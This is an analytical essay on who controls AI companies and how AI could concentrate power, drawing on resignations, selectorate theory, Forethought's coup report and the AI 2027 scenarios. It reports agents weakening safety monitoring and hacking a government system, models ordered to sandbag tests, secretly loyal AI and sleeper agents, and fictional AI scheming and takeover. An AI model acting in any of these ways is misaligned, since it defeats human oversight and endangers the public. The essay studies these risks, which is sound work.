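Employees who object to insiders' decisions can argue or resign. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in seven posts that neither company was acting responsibly. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, the posts had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI and left in a similar protest in 2024. Coxon's complaints include unsafe development practices and a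 tendency to underestimate what AI can do, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News.

Jacob Coxon's former colleagues did not unite against him after he quit Anthropic. Many messages came in from within the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but then, as paddo points out, he published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

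By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

There are good reasons to follow that advice. People who resign give up a salary and often valuable shares, so outsiders have reason to believe them. They can also speak more freely once they have left. Every skilled researcher who stays helps the company build faster, whatever they say in meetings.

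The case against comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which compares leaving an organisation with complaining inside it. The people who care most about quality would complain the loudest, but they are often the first to leave. Hirschman thought Nigeria's state railway could go on running badly partly because its most demanding customers had switched to trucks. The managers of a comfortable monopoly may even welcome the departure of its critics.

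Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 would object to releasing a model without more testing. They resign one at a time, and the company replaces each of them from a pool of applicants in which one in ten would also object. About 10 of its 1,000 researchers would then object. If the 100 had all threatened to leave in the same week, the company would have risked losing a tenth of its researchers at once, and might have agreed to the tests.

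Robinson's departure has another drawback, because outsiders learn about a new model's dangers largely from the reports he used to oversee. If his successor cares less, the reports may get worse, and readers would have trouble noticing.

Staying is not obviously better than leaving. Hirschman also described what happened to officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on. Hubinger can say publicly that Anthropic has no plan and keep his job. That is to the company's credit, but it could also mean that the company has got used to the criticism.

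So far the resignations seem to have changed the public argument more than they changed either company's plans. Anthropic did let in the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed, but it is hard to know how much Coxon had to do with that. Neither man's departure stopped anything, and neither came with a threat that 700 colleagues would also leave.

### Formal and actual control

Formal power was easiest to use when it did not require anyone's cooperation. The department could exclude Anthropic with a letter, but it could not get a better Claude that way because only Anthropic's staff could train one. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company, but he ended up banning it. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty in 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive with four votes and had no way to make 700 employees keep working.

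Timely information mattered as much as votes. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who hear of a product that late can dismiss the person responsible, but they can't prevent the launch. Australia's ministers and Grok's users were in an even weaker position, because they also found out late and couldn't dismiss anyone.

Insiders' own control can also be incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

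When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, the pressure that reversed the decision came mostly from employees. They used their leverage to reinstate an executive rather than restrain one. Their threat to quit worked because OpenAI could not then have trained or run its models without them.

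## Would people outside the firms keep any leverage?

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Most people influence large institutions for a similar reason, although they rarely have to make threats. Governments need their taxes, armies need them as soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. AI could take this leverage away even if people stay in charge of every AI system, because an institution that runs on AI needs far fewer people.

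### Why institutions serve the people they need

*Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), the longer version of their paper on competitive pressure, illustrates this with a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can buy one almost anywhere without having to campaign for it. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and the buyers can pay because somebody needs their work too.

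Kulveit and colleagues use the term "implicit alignment" for the way an institution gives people roughly what they want because it depends on their labour and thought. Explicit alignment comes from what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

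States depend on workers for taxes, and they need most of them to pay without resisting. A state that wanted educated workers and willing soldiers had a selfish reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, who can refuse orders and whose families he cannot treat too badly. Officials can also soften some effects of a harsh law by using their own judgement when they apply it.

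States funded mainly by oil come closest to not needing their people. Political scientists call them rentier states because most of their income is rent from something they own. Such a government hardly has to tax its citizens, so they take less part in politics, and it can pay the army and the leading families to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that other governments might come to behave the same way if most of their tax revenue came from a few AI companies.

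The comparison is more a warning than a forecast. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their example does not show what would happen in a country that could do without its citizens' work and taxes.

Redistributing AI profits would solve only part of the problem. A government could tax them heavily and pay everyone a good income, and most people might live better than now. But they would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. A worker who dislikes her employer can look for another, but she would have only one source of basic income.

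### Overseers whom the firm does not need

Suppose a country has 50 million workers who each pay $10,000 a year in tax, so the government collects $500 billion. AI then takes over nearly all the work, and five dominant firms run the economy. The founders believe in human oversight, so the firms employ 100,000 well-paid people to watch the AI. The firms pay $800 billion a year in tax, and the overseers pay $50,000 each.

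The government is now 61 percent richer, and people can still correct or stop every AI system. But people's work provides 0.6 percent of the government's revenue, down from 100 percent. The other 49.9 million people have no work, so they cannot strike.

People outside the firms would have little leverage as customers either. Their money would come from the government, which would get it by taxing the firms. A firm that pays $100 in tax and gets it back when people buy its products is left worse off by what the products cost to make.

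The overseers themselves would have little leverage if, as the shelter argument holds, a firm with market power can afford reviewers it does not need to survive. They could refuse to approve the AI's decisions until the firm met their demands, but a founder who tired of the dispute could let the AI run without them the same day. They would have real leverage if the law required a person's approval, because the firm could not then legally sell its services during a strike. Even then, they might use that leverage to raise their own pay.

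### How many supporters does a leader need?

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain why a leader's spending depends on how many people he has to please. Their selectorate theory separates the selectorate, everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in power. That coalition may be tens of millions of voters for an elected president but only a few dozen officers for a military ruler.

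A leader can reward supporters with private benefits, such as cash, or with public goods, such as clean air, that also reach everyone else. In a simplified version, he has a budget B and needs W supporters. He buys an amount g of the public good at a price p per unit, gives each supporter a private reward x, and tries to make each supporter as content as possible:

maximise √g + √x, subject to pg + Wx = B

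The square roots mean that each extra unit pleases a supporter less than the one before. The leader has found the best split when the last dollar does as much good either way. A dollar of public good adds 1/(2p√g) to each supporter's contentment, and a dollar of private rewards, shared among all of them, adds 1/(2W√x). These are equal when W√x = p√g, which makes x = p²g/W². The private rewards then cost p²g/W in total, so the public good's share of spending is

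pg / (pg + p²g/W) = W / (W + p)

Suppose the leader has $1 billion, and the public good is clean air, at $1,000 for each tonne of pollution removed.

| Supporters needed | Share spent on clean air | Tonnes removed | Reward for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 999,000 | $1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 9,900 | $99 million |

The leader has the same character in every row. A thousand dollars can either remove a tonne of pollution for everybody or be split among the leader's supporters. Split among a million supporters, it comes to a tenth of a cent each. Split among ten, it comes to $100 each, so they would rather have the money.

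The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on the square roots and on a price I chose. The model also leaves out the leader's own wishes. A ruler who loves clean air might pay for it whatever his supporters want, much as a founder might pay for human reviewers. Another omission is how easily the leader can replace his supporters, which is important in the full theory. Supporters who know they are easy to replace will stay loyal for less, so the leader can keep more for himself.

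The simple model's most important omission is the work that produces the $1 billion. A real dictator with ten supporters still needs millions of people to produce the money, and they can work slowly, hide their income, emigrate or rebel. He therefore has some reason to provide roads and schools that his ten supporters would never ask for. AI could remove that reason by doing the work instead, so the model may describe an automated economy better than it describes any country that has existed.

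It also shows why counting overseers can mislead. Adding a thousand reviewers raises W by a thousand only if the people at the top would lose their positions without them. In 2023, OpenAI's board could not run the company without about 700 employees. With W at 700 and p still at 1,000, the public share is 41 percent. If seven engineers and a great deal of AI were enough to run the company, the share would be 0.7 percent.

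### Many hands

A ruler or chief executive who needs many people to carry out an order runs the risk that some of them will refuse it or expose it, which is known as the many-hands check. Suppose each person who hears a bad enough order has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. If ten people must know, the leader has an 82 percent chance of keeping the secret. With 100 people, the chance falls to 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

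But real people's decisions depend on what they expect others to do. The LessWrong essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* describes a coup as a coordination problem, in which a soldier will probably join if he expects the others to and stay in barracks if he doesn't. AI systems loyal to a leader would not wait to see what others did, so he would not have to persuade anyone that he was going to win.

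Rulers' need for many people's cooperation has often failed to restrain them. Hadshar notes that the Khmer Rouge needed a great many people to kill a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Fear, ideology or habit can lead people to obey terrible orders. But rulers have had to spend money and effort to secure that obedience, and they could never be sure of it.

Large projects have also needed many people who thought the work worthwhile or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to Hadshar. Leading AI companies were small by comparison even before AI began to do much of their work.

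Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Research is less automated, but that is changing quickly. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it may be quite inaccurate. Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its production code, but about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

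People still make most of the decisions about what AI-written code should do. For now, automation may have given the remaining engineers more leverage. If one of them directs what used to be a whole team's work, the company loses more when she resigns. But ten people are easier to buy off than 700, and she keeps that leverage only until AI can direct the work as well as she does.

Human reviewers can benefit outsiders because they are witnesses. If 100 reviewers could see an order like the one above, the chance that at least one of them exposed it would be 87 percent. A sheltered firm that kept its reviewers would therefore be harder to use for a secret purpose than one that had dismissed them. But reviewers who saw only the AI's answers to customers would not learn what the chief executive had told the AI to do.

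### How AI could help a few people seize a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies where advanced AI may lead. They describe three risk factors, and a single attempt could involve all of them.

Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that obey one person or a small group. This could happen without any plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system will therefore carry out a legal but dangerous order, such as making the next generation of AI obey one executive.

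Good human oversight inside the firm does not remove this danger and could make it worse. The better insiders are at correcting an AI system until it does what they want, the more useful the system is to any of them who want power.

An AI system could be secretly loyal to someone other than the users it appears to serve. Building this loyalty into a major model would take a lot of technical work today, and colleagues would probably notice. But a chief executive whose developers were all AI could order them to do it, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they get a chance to act.

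Anthropic cannot alter Claude once the Department of War has installed it, but that would not protect against a secret loyalty already in the model when it arrived.

A few people might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than everybody else can use. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become better at hacking or designing weapons, companies may have good reasons to keep them from the public and most of their own staff. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted access for himself, and Forethought doubts that employees could stop him. If the model obeyed him, he could also order it to do badly in tests so that outsiders would underestimate it.

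The report argues that a coup would not need to defeat the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

All of this requires AI much more capable than the systems that existed when the report appeared in April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties would also be most dangerous if governments and armies had put AI into important positions. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and generals have good reason to be careful with machines that might turn on them. Forethought replies that military competition or a crisis could rush them into using such machines.

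A rule that a person must decide on each attack would help prevent this, because soldiers could still refuse. Anthropic defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough. The many-hands check would be a reason to keep the ban even if Claude became perfectly reliable.

### A lead of a few months

Exclusive access would matter much less if rivals had equally good AI. Cotra notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and she finds ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But she thinks a gap of a few months could become far more serious once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

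If the leading company is three months ahead and AI makes research ten times faster, its lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, about the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even if its rivals speed up too and stay only three months behind, for those three months the leader has something like GPT-5 while the rest of the world defends itself with something like GPT-4. The leader may be able to use that time to make its advantage permanent.

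Cotra describes two ways it might do so. The company could sell its AI to the government after training it to put the company's values or the chief executive's orders first. She compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military. One of her remedies is meant to close the gap by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

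The size of the gap depends on how much AI speeds up research, which Cotra treats as uncertain. New ideas also need testing, and experiments use scarce computing power no matter how many AI researchers propose them. In October, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. By late November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Amodei says something similar about Anthropic. None of this amounts to a tenfold speed-up, but it makes the early part of Cotra's argument more plausible than it was a year ago.

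### What are the odds?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought newsletter piece posted on the forum LessWrong on 26 November, gives a probability of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. In its estimate, routes that depend on the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8 percent.

Both figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both hold would have to halve the estimates, to about 12 and 4 percent, before adding any risk from other futures. The estimates are best read as one informed person's opinion, because they combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and nonplus gives wide ranges.

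People usually want human oversight because an AI system might not do what its controllers intend, but the estimate assumes that it will. So nonplus thinks that even if efforts to control AI succeed completely, there is nearly a one in four chance that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of everyone else. About two dozen people choose the boards of the five leading American companies, few enough to fit under that limit, although they are rivals and have shown little sign of wanting to rule jointly.

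Most of the 23 percent involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. The figure for company leaders is lower, at 8 percent, because a government would probably notice that a firm on its territory was gaining too much power, and could step in. That explanation applies only to a firm acting against its government, so the 8 percent apparently leaves out partnerships between the two. AI companies are therefore involved in more than 8 percent of the total, since one of them would supply the AI in such a partnership.

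### What would the vote be worth?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, argues that people who lost their economic leverage could still vote. It proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. Voters could tax these companies and share out the money, keep AI out of critical sectors, or let only trustworthy companies grow large. Taxing the companies might also do less harm than taxing people, because people may work less if they keep less of their pay, while AI may not value leisure. Critics might object that such companies would speed up humanity's loss of influence. Arbel and colleagues answer that without their proposal, the money from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology.

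The selectorate model supports this reply. W is the number of supporters a leader needs, which in a democracy depends on votes, not on who has a job. In the model, a president who needed 70 million votes to win would spend almost everything on public goods, even if none of those voters worked. Most real pensioners, for example, no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies are famously afraid to cut their pensions.

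But votes count only while the people who run the state obey the result. Pensioners' votes count because workers, soldiers and officials, who expect to grow old themselves, would not accept a cancelled election. If AI did all those people's jobs, whether the result was obeyed would depend on who controlled the AI.

Elections might also lose their force even if nobody cancels them. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones, until votes have little influence on the decisions. Hadshar adds that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, and that AI may change things too quickly for elections to keep up. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, a quarter of a US House member's two-year term.

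Rich democracies have been durable so far. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's observation that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had fallen, though it adds that Turkey now makes this doubtful. AI should make democracies much richer. But oil states can be rich without being democratic, so whether a country's wealth comes from its people may matter more than how rich it is.

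### Can governments and rivals hold a firm back?

A government has courts, police and authority over a company's electricity supply, and a national government could close most data centres on its territory within days. The US government cut Anthropic off from military business with a letter. But officials can stop only what they know about. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that its agent had broken into a government system, and a chief executive planning a coup would not tell the government.

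A government that can stop a company may prefer to take it over. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The executive branch would then have a large say in the most advanced AI's goals and in which models are released. Automation would make such a takeover easier. Hegseth could not get a better Claude by force in 2026 because only Anthropic's staff could train one. If Claude could train its own successor, officials might need only the data centres and the passwords.

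Hadshar acknowledges that stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for an official to do so. People outside both the government and the companies would be safest if each side could stop the other and neither could take the other over, but that balance is hard to keep when one side supplies the AI the other depends on.

Rivals could also restrain a firm. If the fast followers that Goldstein and Salib describe keep catching up, no firm will have exclusive access to the best AI for long, and a customer who distrusts one firm's AI can check it against another's. Open-weight models help too, although running them at scale still requires chips from a few manufacturers.

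But people can lose leverage even if no company pulls ahead. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that automation still shifts power from workers to the owners of capital in that case, because ownership is much more concentrated than labour. Five equally matched firms would compete for customers who have money, but not to hire people whose work AI does better and more cheaply.

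Some workers would keep their leverage for longer. The same essay predicts that demand for human carers and pastors will last, because many people want a person in those jobs, and that doctors and lawyers will defend the licences that keep others out of their work. But licences protect doctors only while the legislature keeps the licensing laws, so their leverage at work would depend on whether legislators still had to care what doctors and patients thought.

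## Is control by a few humans better than control by none?

Even if most people lose their leverage, it could matter a great deal whether a few humans control AI or nobody does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes both possibilities, almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote the story as a forecast of how AI might become far more capable than people. When it came out in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match human abilities in general, though they thought it would more likely than not happen later.

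### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain relies on an AI system called Agent-4 for its research, and its staff have reason to fear that Agent-4 is pursuing goals of its own. The story then splits into alternative endings.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which makes sure its successor will serve it. The successor convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In 2029 the two countries agree on a peace deal that is really a bargain between their AI systems. Human leaders and managers only appear to be in charge. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to free the land they live on for its factories.

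In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6 to 4 to slow down, so one switched vote would have made it a tie. Engineers replace Agent-4 with a less capable system that reasons in plain English, so they can see when it is plotting. Over the next few months, they use it to develop successors that do what people intend.

The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead. To protect it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power slowly puts OpenBrain ahead again. This is the shelter argument on a national scale, because OpenBrain can be cautious largely because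 the government has removed its competitors at home.

### What the committee controls

After the merger, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The AI follows a written specification of its goals and rules, which nobody may change without the committee's approval. The committee's orders override those of anyone else on the project. Each member can read the logs of everybody's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for any member to use the AI to plot against the others.

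The public sees much less and gets a smaller version of the AI, with secret instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. During the 2028 presidential election, the committee gives both parties equal use of the AI, partly out of principle and partly because somebody might otherwise talk to the press. When voters ask the vice president who controls the AI, he mentions a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress to control it, but the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. Committee members also discuss with the AI whether it should serve everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoid answering.

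Most people do well. Poverty ends, many diseases become curable, and anyone who loses a job gets a basic income. Some people become trillionaires, but even they rank below the few people who control the AI.

In an appendix to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors doubt that the committee could hold such power for long without interfering in politics. Sooner or later people would realise how powerful it was and demand that it answer to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give up its power or use the AI to end democracy.

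They find both outcomes plausible. Some committee members might prefer that many people share power, and could warn the press or Congress about colleagues who did not. The AI would not take sides while the committee was split, so Congress could still have real influence. But other members might be ruthless, or might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. The AI could also offer them a bloodless plan that was unlikely to fail and even looked democratic.

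The AI Futures Project does not recommend the slowdown ending, which it calls a best guess at how the world might muddle through, with luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, is more pessimistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), its review, praises the story but treats the race ending as the only realistic one, because the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, people who try to keep AI under the control of a few humans would probably end up with no humans in control.

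In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen instead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the earlier scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new one, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, and its power is spread widely in a way that people can still reverse. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team thinks a slower pace could ease problems including the concentration of AI power in countries and companies.

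### Could a human ruler be worse?

Most readers would probably still choose the committee over the biological weapons. A few months before the story came out, Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, compared a future in which a person uses AI to take over the world with one in which AI takes over. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), he argued that the choice between them is less obvious than it looks.

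Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, because of how each is shaped. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still rewards this. Developers train an AI on human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty, but then spend a long time rewarding it for being helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor it more closely than parents or police can monitor people, and can sometimes read its reasoning.

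Davidson expects anyone who seizes the world to be unusually high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. People also take revenge, and some enjoy causing pain, whereas an AI with strange goals might be indifferent to people but would have no reason to torment them. Finally, an AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable, while a human ruler might blunder with threats or dangerous technologies. Davidson admits that a human who followed good AI advice could avoid such blunders.

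There is some evidence that AI systems behave decently, but it is thin. One commenter on the post collected experiments with games that economists use to study cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. In another game, later generations of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept helping one another, while agents based on GPT-4o stopped. These models are now old, and the games had no real stakes, whereas the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in 2026 were doing real work.

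### Why an AI takeover would be bad news about AI

Davidson's most important concession is that an AI takeover would mean alignment had failed. Developers try to make AI systems accept correction, so one that seized power would have escaped at least that part of its training, and perhaps also the part meant to shape its values. He illustrates the problem with a graph of two bell curves, which some invented numbers can help explain.

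Score values on a scale where the average person gets 0 and higher is better, and suppose that only those who score below −1 would seize power. If the scores have average m and standard deviation s, which measures how widely they vary, the average score of those who would seize power is

m − s × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (−1 − m) / s

φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a.

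| Assumption | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those who would seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| AI, when its values are hard to predict | 1 | 3 | −2.8 |
| AI, when its values are as predictable as people's | 1 | 1 | −1.4 |
| People, if they vary more than expected | 0 | 2 | −2.3 |

In this example, AI systems have better values than humans on average, but the ones that seize power can still be much worse than the humans who do. The answer depends mostly on how much values vary within each group, and nobody knows how much they will vary among AI systems that don't exist yet.

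Davidson then argues that the graph underrates AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and limits than on what it wants in the long run. An AI with admirable aims might seize power because it expected to use it well. If its values did not affect that decision, the AI that took over would still have an average score of 1, well above the human's. He also expects AI to care about things that people can recognise, because people and AI seem to use similar concepts.

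He has two more worries about his own argument. First, future systems will do much of their learning in automated environments, such as coding tasks that a program grades, which may teach them to want to finish on time and avoid anything unnecessary. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things that nobody would value. Second, a human dictator might behave better after winning, because someone who already rules the world has less to gain from hurting people.

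Davidson still leans towards AI. The edited version, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, has the same conclusion but changes one important word. Davidson first wrote that developers only ever reward AI for "being nice and helpful", and the edited version replaces "being" with "appearing".

### The replies

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several people objected to that step, arguing that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well throughout its training whatever its goals, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. Its good record would therefore reveal nothing about its goals. Another commenter pointed out that training often instils goals that nobody intended. For instance, an image classifier that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. Researchers can spot such a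 mistake in a simple system, but the goals of a complicated one might not make sense to them.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who publicly agreed with Coxon in 2026, thought Davidson was right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. But AI takeovers would happen mostly in cases where alignment is hard.

Suppose that alignment is easy in 80 of 100 possible worlds and hard in the other 20. AI takes over in 5 percent of the easy worlds and half of the hard ones, so there are 4 takeovers in easy worlds and 10 in hard ones. Suppose also that life under an AI ruler is worth 60 points out of 100 in an easy world and nothing in a hard one. Life under an AI ruler is then worth 17 points on average across the 14 takeovers. A human ruler worth 40 points would be a much better bet, even though the AI would rule better in the 80 easy worlds. If alignment were hard in only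 one world out of 100, the average would rise to 54 points and the AI would be the better bet.

One participant recalled that the question had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering. The participant also remembered that various people on LessWrong had considered it and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average across the possible outcomes. After reading Davidson's arguments, the participant still thought so, with significant uncertainty.

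The main reason to prefer control by a few humans is the risk of extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity dead, whereas many possible AI goals would leave no room for people. One reply was that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed the cooperation of millions, and if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. Some commenters also thought extinction would be better than life under a ruler who wanted to make people suffer.

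People who would rather see an AI in control than a human tend to think that training shapes an AI's values reliably and that absolute power goes to the worst humans. People who prefer human control tend to think that an AI able to seize power has probably been hiding its goals. Better arguments probably won't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how hard alignment is, and the companies are still finding that out.

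### A firm is not a dictator

A firm that merely keeps its human reviewers is a much milder case than any of these. Davidson's argument about ruthless people applies to someone who has decided to take over the world. The founders of a sheltered firm have decided to pay for reviewers they could do without, which if anything counts in their favour. They aren't a random sample of people either, since building a leading AI company takes ambition, but few ambitious people want to rule the world.

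The alternative is usually milder than an AI takeover, too. A firm that dismisses its reviewers gets more uncorrected mistakes, and perhaps a gradual loss of control that somebody could still reverse. The takeover debate therefore can't settle whether a sheltered firm is better or worse than a competitive one, but it does show what might be at stake if AI became capable enough to make either firm's choices permanent.

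Oversight inside a firm can also protect people outside it. In the slowdown ending, some members of the committee fantasise about making the AI secretly loyal to themselves. They hold back partly because the safety team can now read the AI's reasoning and would probably notice a hidden loyalty as well as a hidden plot. This works only while the safety team is willing to report its own bosses. A LessWrong commenter added that guarding models well is another protection, because whoever steals one may be worse than the people who built it.

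### What a few humans would still have in common with everyone else

Another commenter listed advantages of Stalin over "Clippy", the imaginary AI that turns everything into paper clips. Stalin had to sleep, and he wanted other people's approval. He had one body, which somebody could harm, so he had to cooperate with at least some people. He was also going to die, and his successors had a decent chance of wanting things to go well for everyone.

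Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks the new Soviet leaders ordered an amnesty that released about 1.2 million prisoners. Three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes. But the new leaders kept the one-party state, so people had kinder rulers but still no say in choosing them.

AI might remove these human limits. A ruler with very advanced AI could perhaps stop ageing, be well protected from assassins and have the AI work while he slept. The founders of today's companies will presumably grow old and be replaced, but outsiders may have no say in who replaces them. At Anthropic, for example, the trustees will go on electing one another after the founders have gone.

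A dictator's need for company might last longer. Most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people, whether they want love, admiration or obedience, and he can't get these from an empty planet. Unfortunately, one traditional way to get obedience is to frighten everyone. AI companions might satisfy him just as well, since developers could make them funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people. The commenters disagreed about whether most people would accept this substitute, but Character.AI and similar services have shown that some would, at least for part of the day.

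The strongest reason to prefer even a bad human ruler is that things can change while people are alive, and extinction ends that chance. But people might also survive an AI takeover. Hadshar points out that an AI might leave humans on Earth and go off to do something else, or later change its own goals. Human rule therefore has a clear advantage over extinction but a much smaller one over an AI that leaves people alive.

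### Would the few ever share their power?

There is some historical support for the hope that narrow control could widen later. Kings, landowners and generals have often given other people the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites did so in the nineteenth century mainly because they feared revolution. The poor knew that the elite could take back any benefits once the danger had passed, so the elite extended the vote to make its promise of continued benefits credible.

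In 2004, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico gave a different explanation for why Britain extended the vote. Politicians were winning the support of a small electorate with favours, while the growing cities badly needed clean water and sewers. They argued that part of the elite wanted more people to vote because politicians would then have to spend money on public services to please them.

Both explanations become much weaker once rulers have obedient AI. People can't threaten a revolution against an army of drones, so the rulers don't need to make a credible promise. Lizzeri and Persico's explanation holds up a little better, because members of a divided elite might still want outside allies against one another. The AI Futures Project relies on a similar division when it imagines some committee members turning to Congress. But this works only while the committee is divided, and members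 who expect to lose have a strong reason to make a private deal first.

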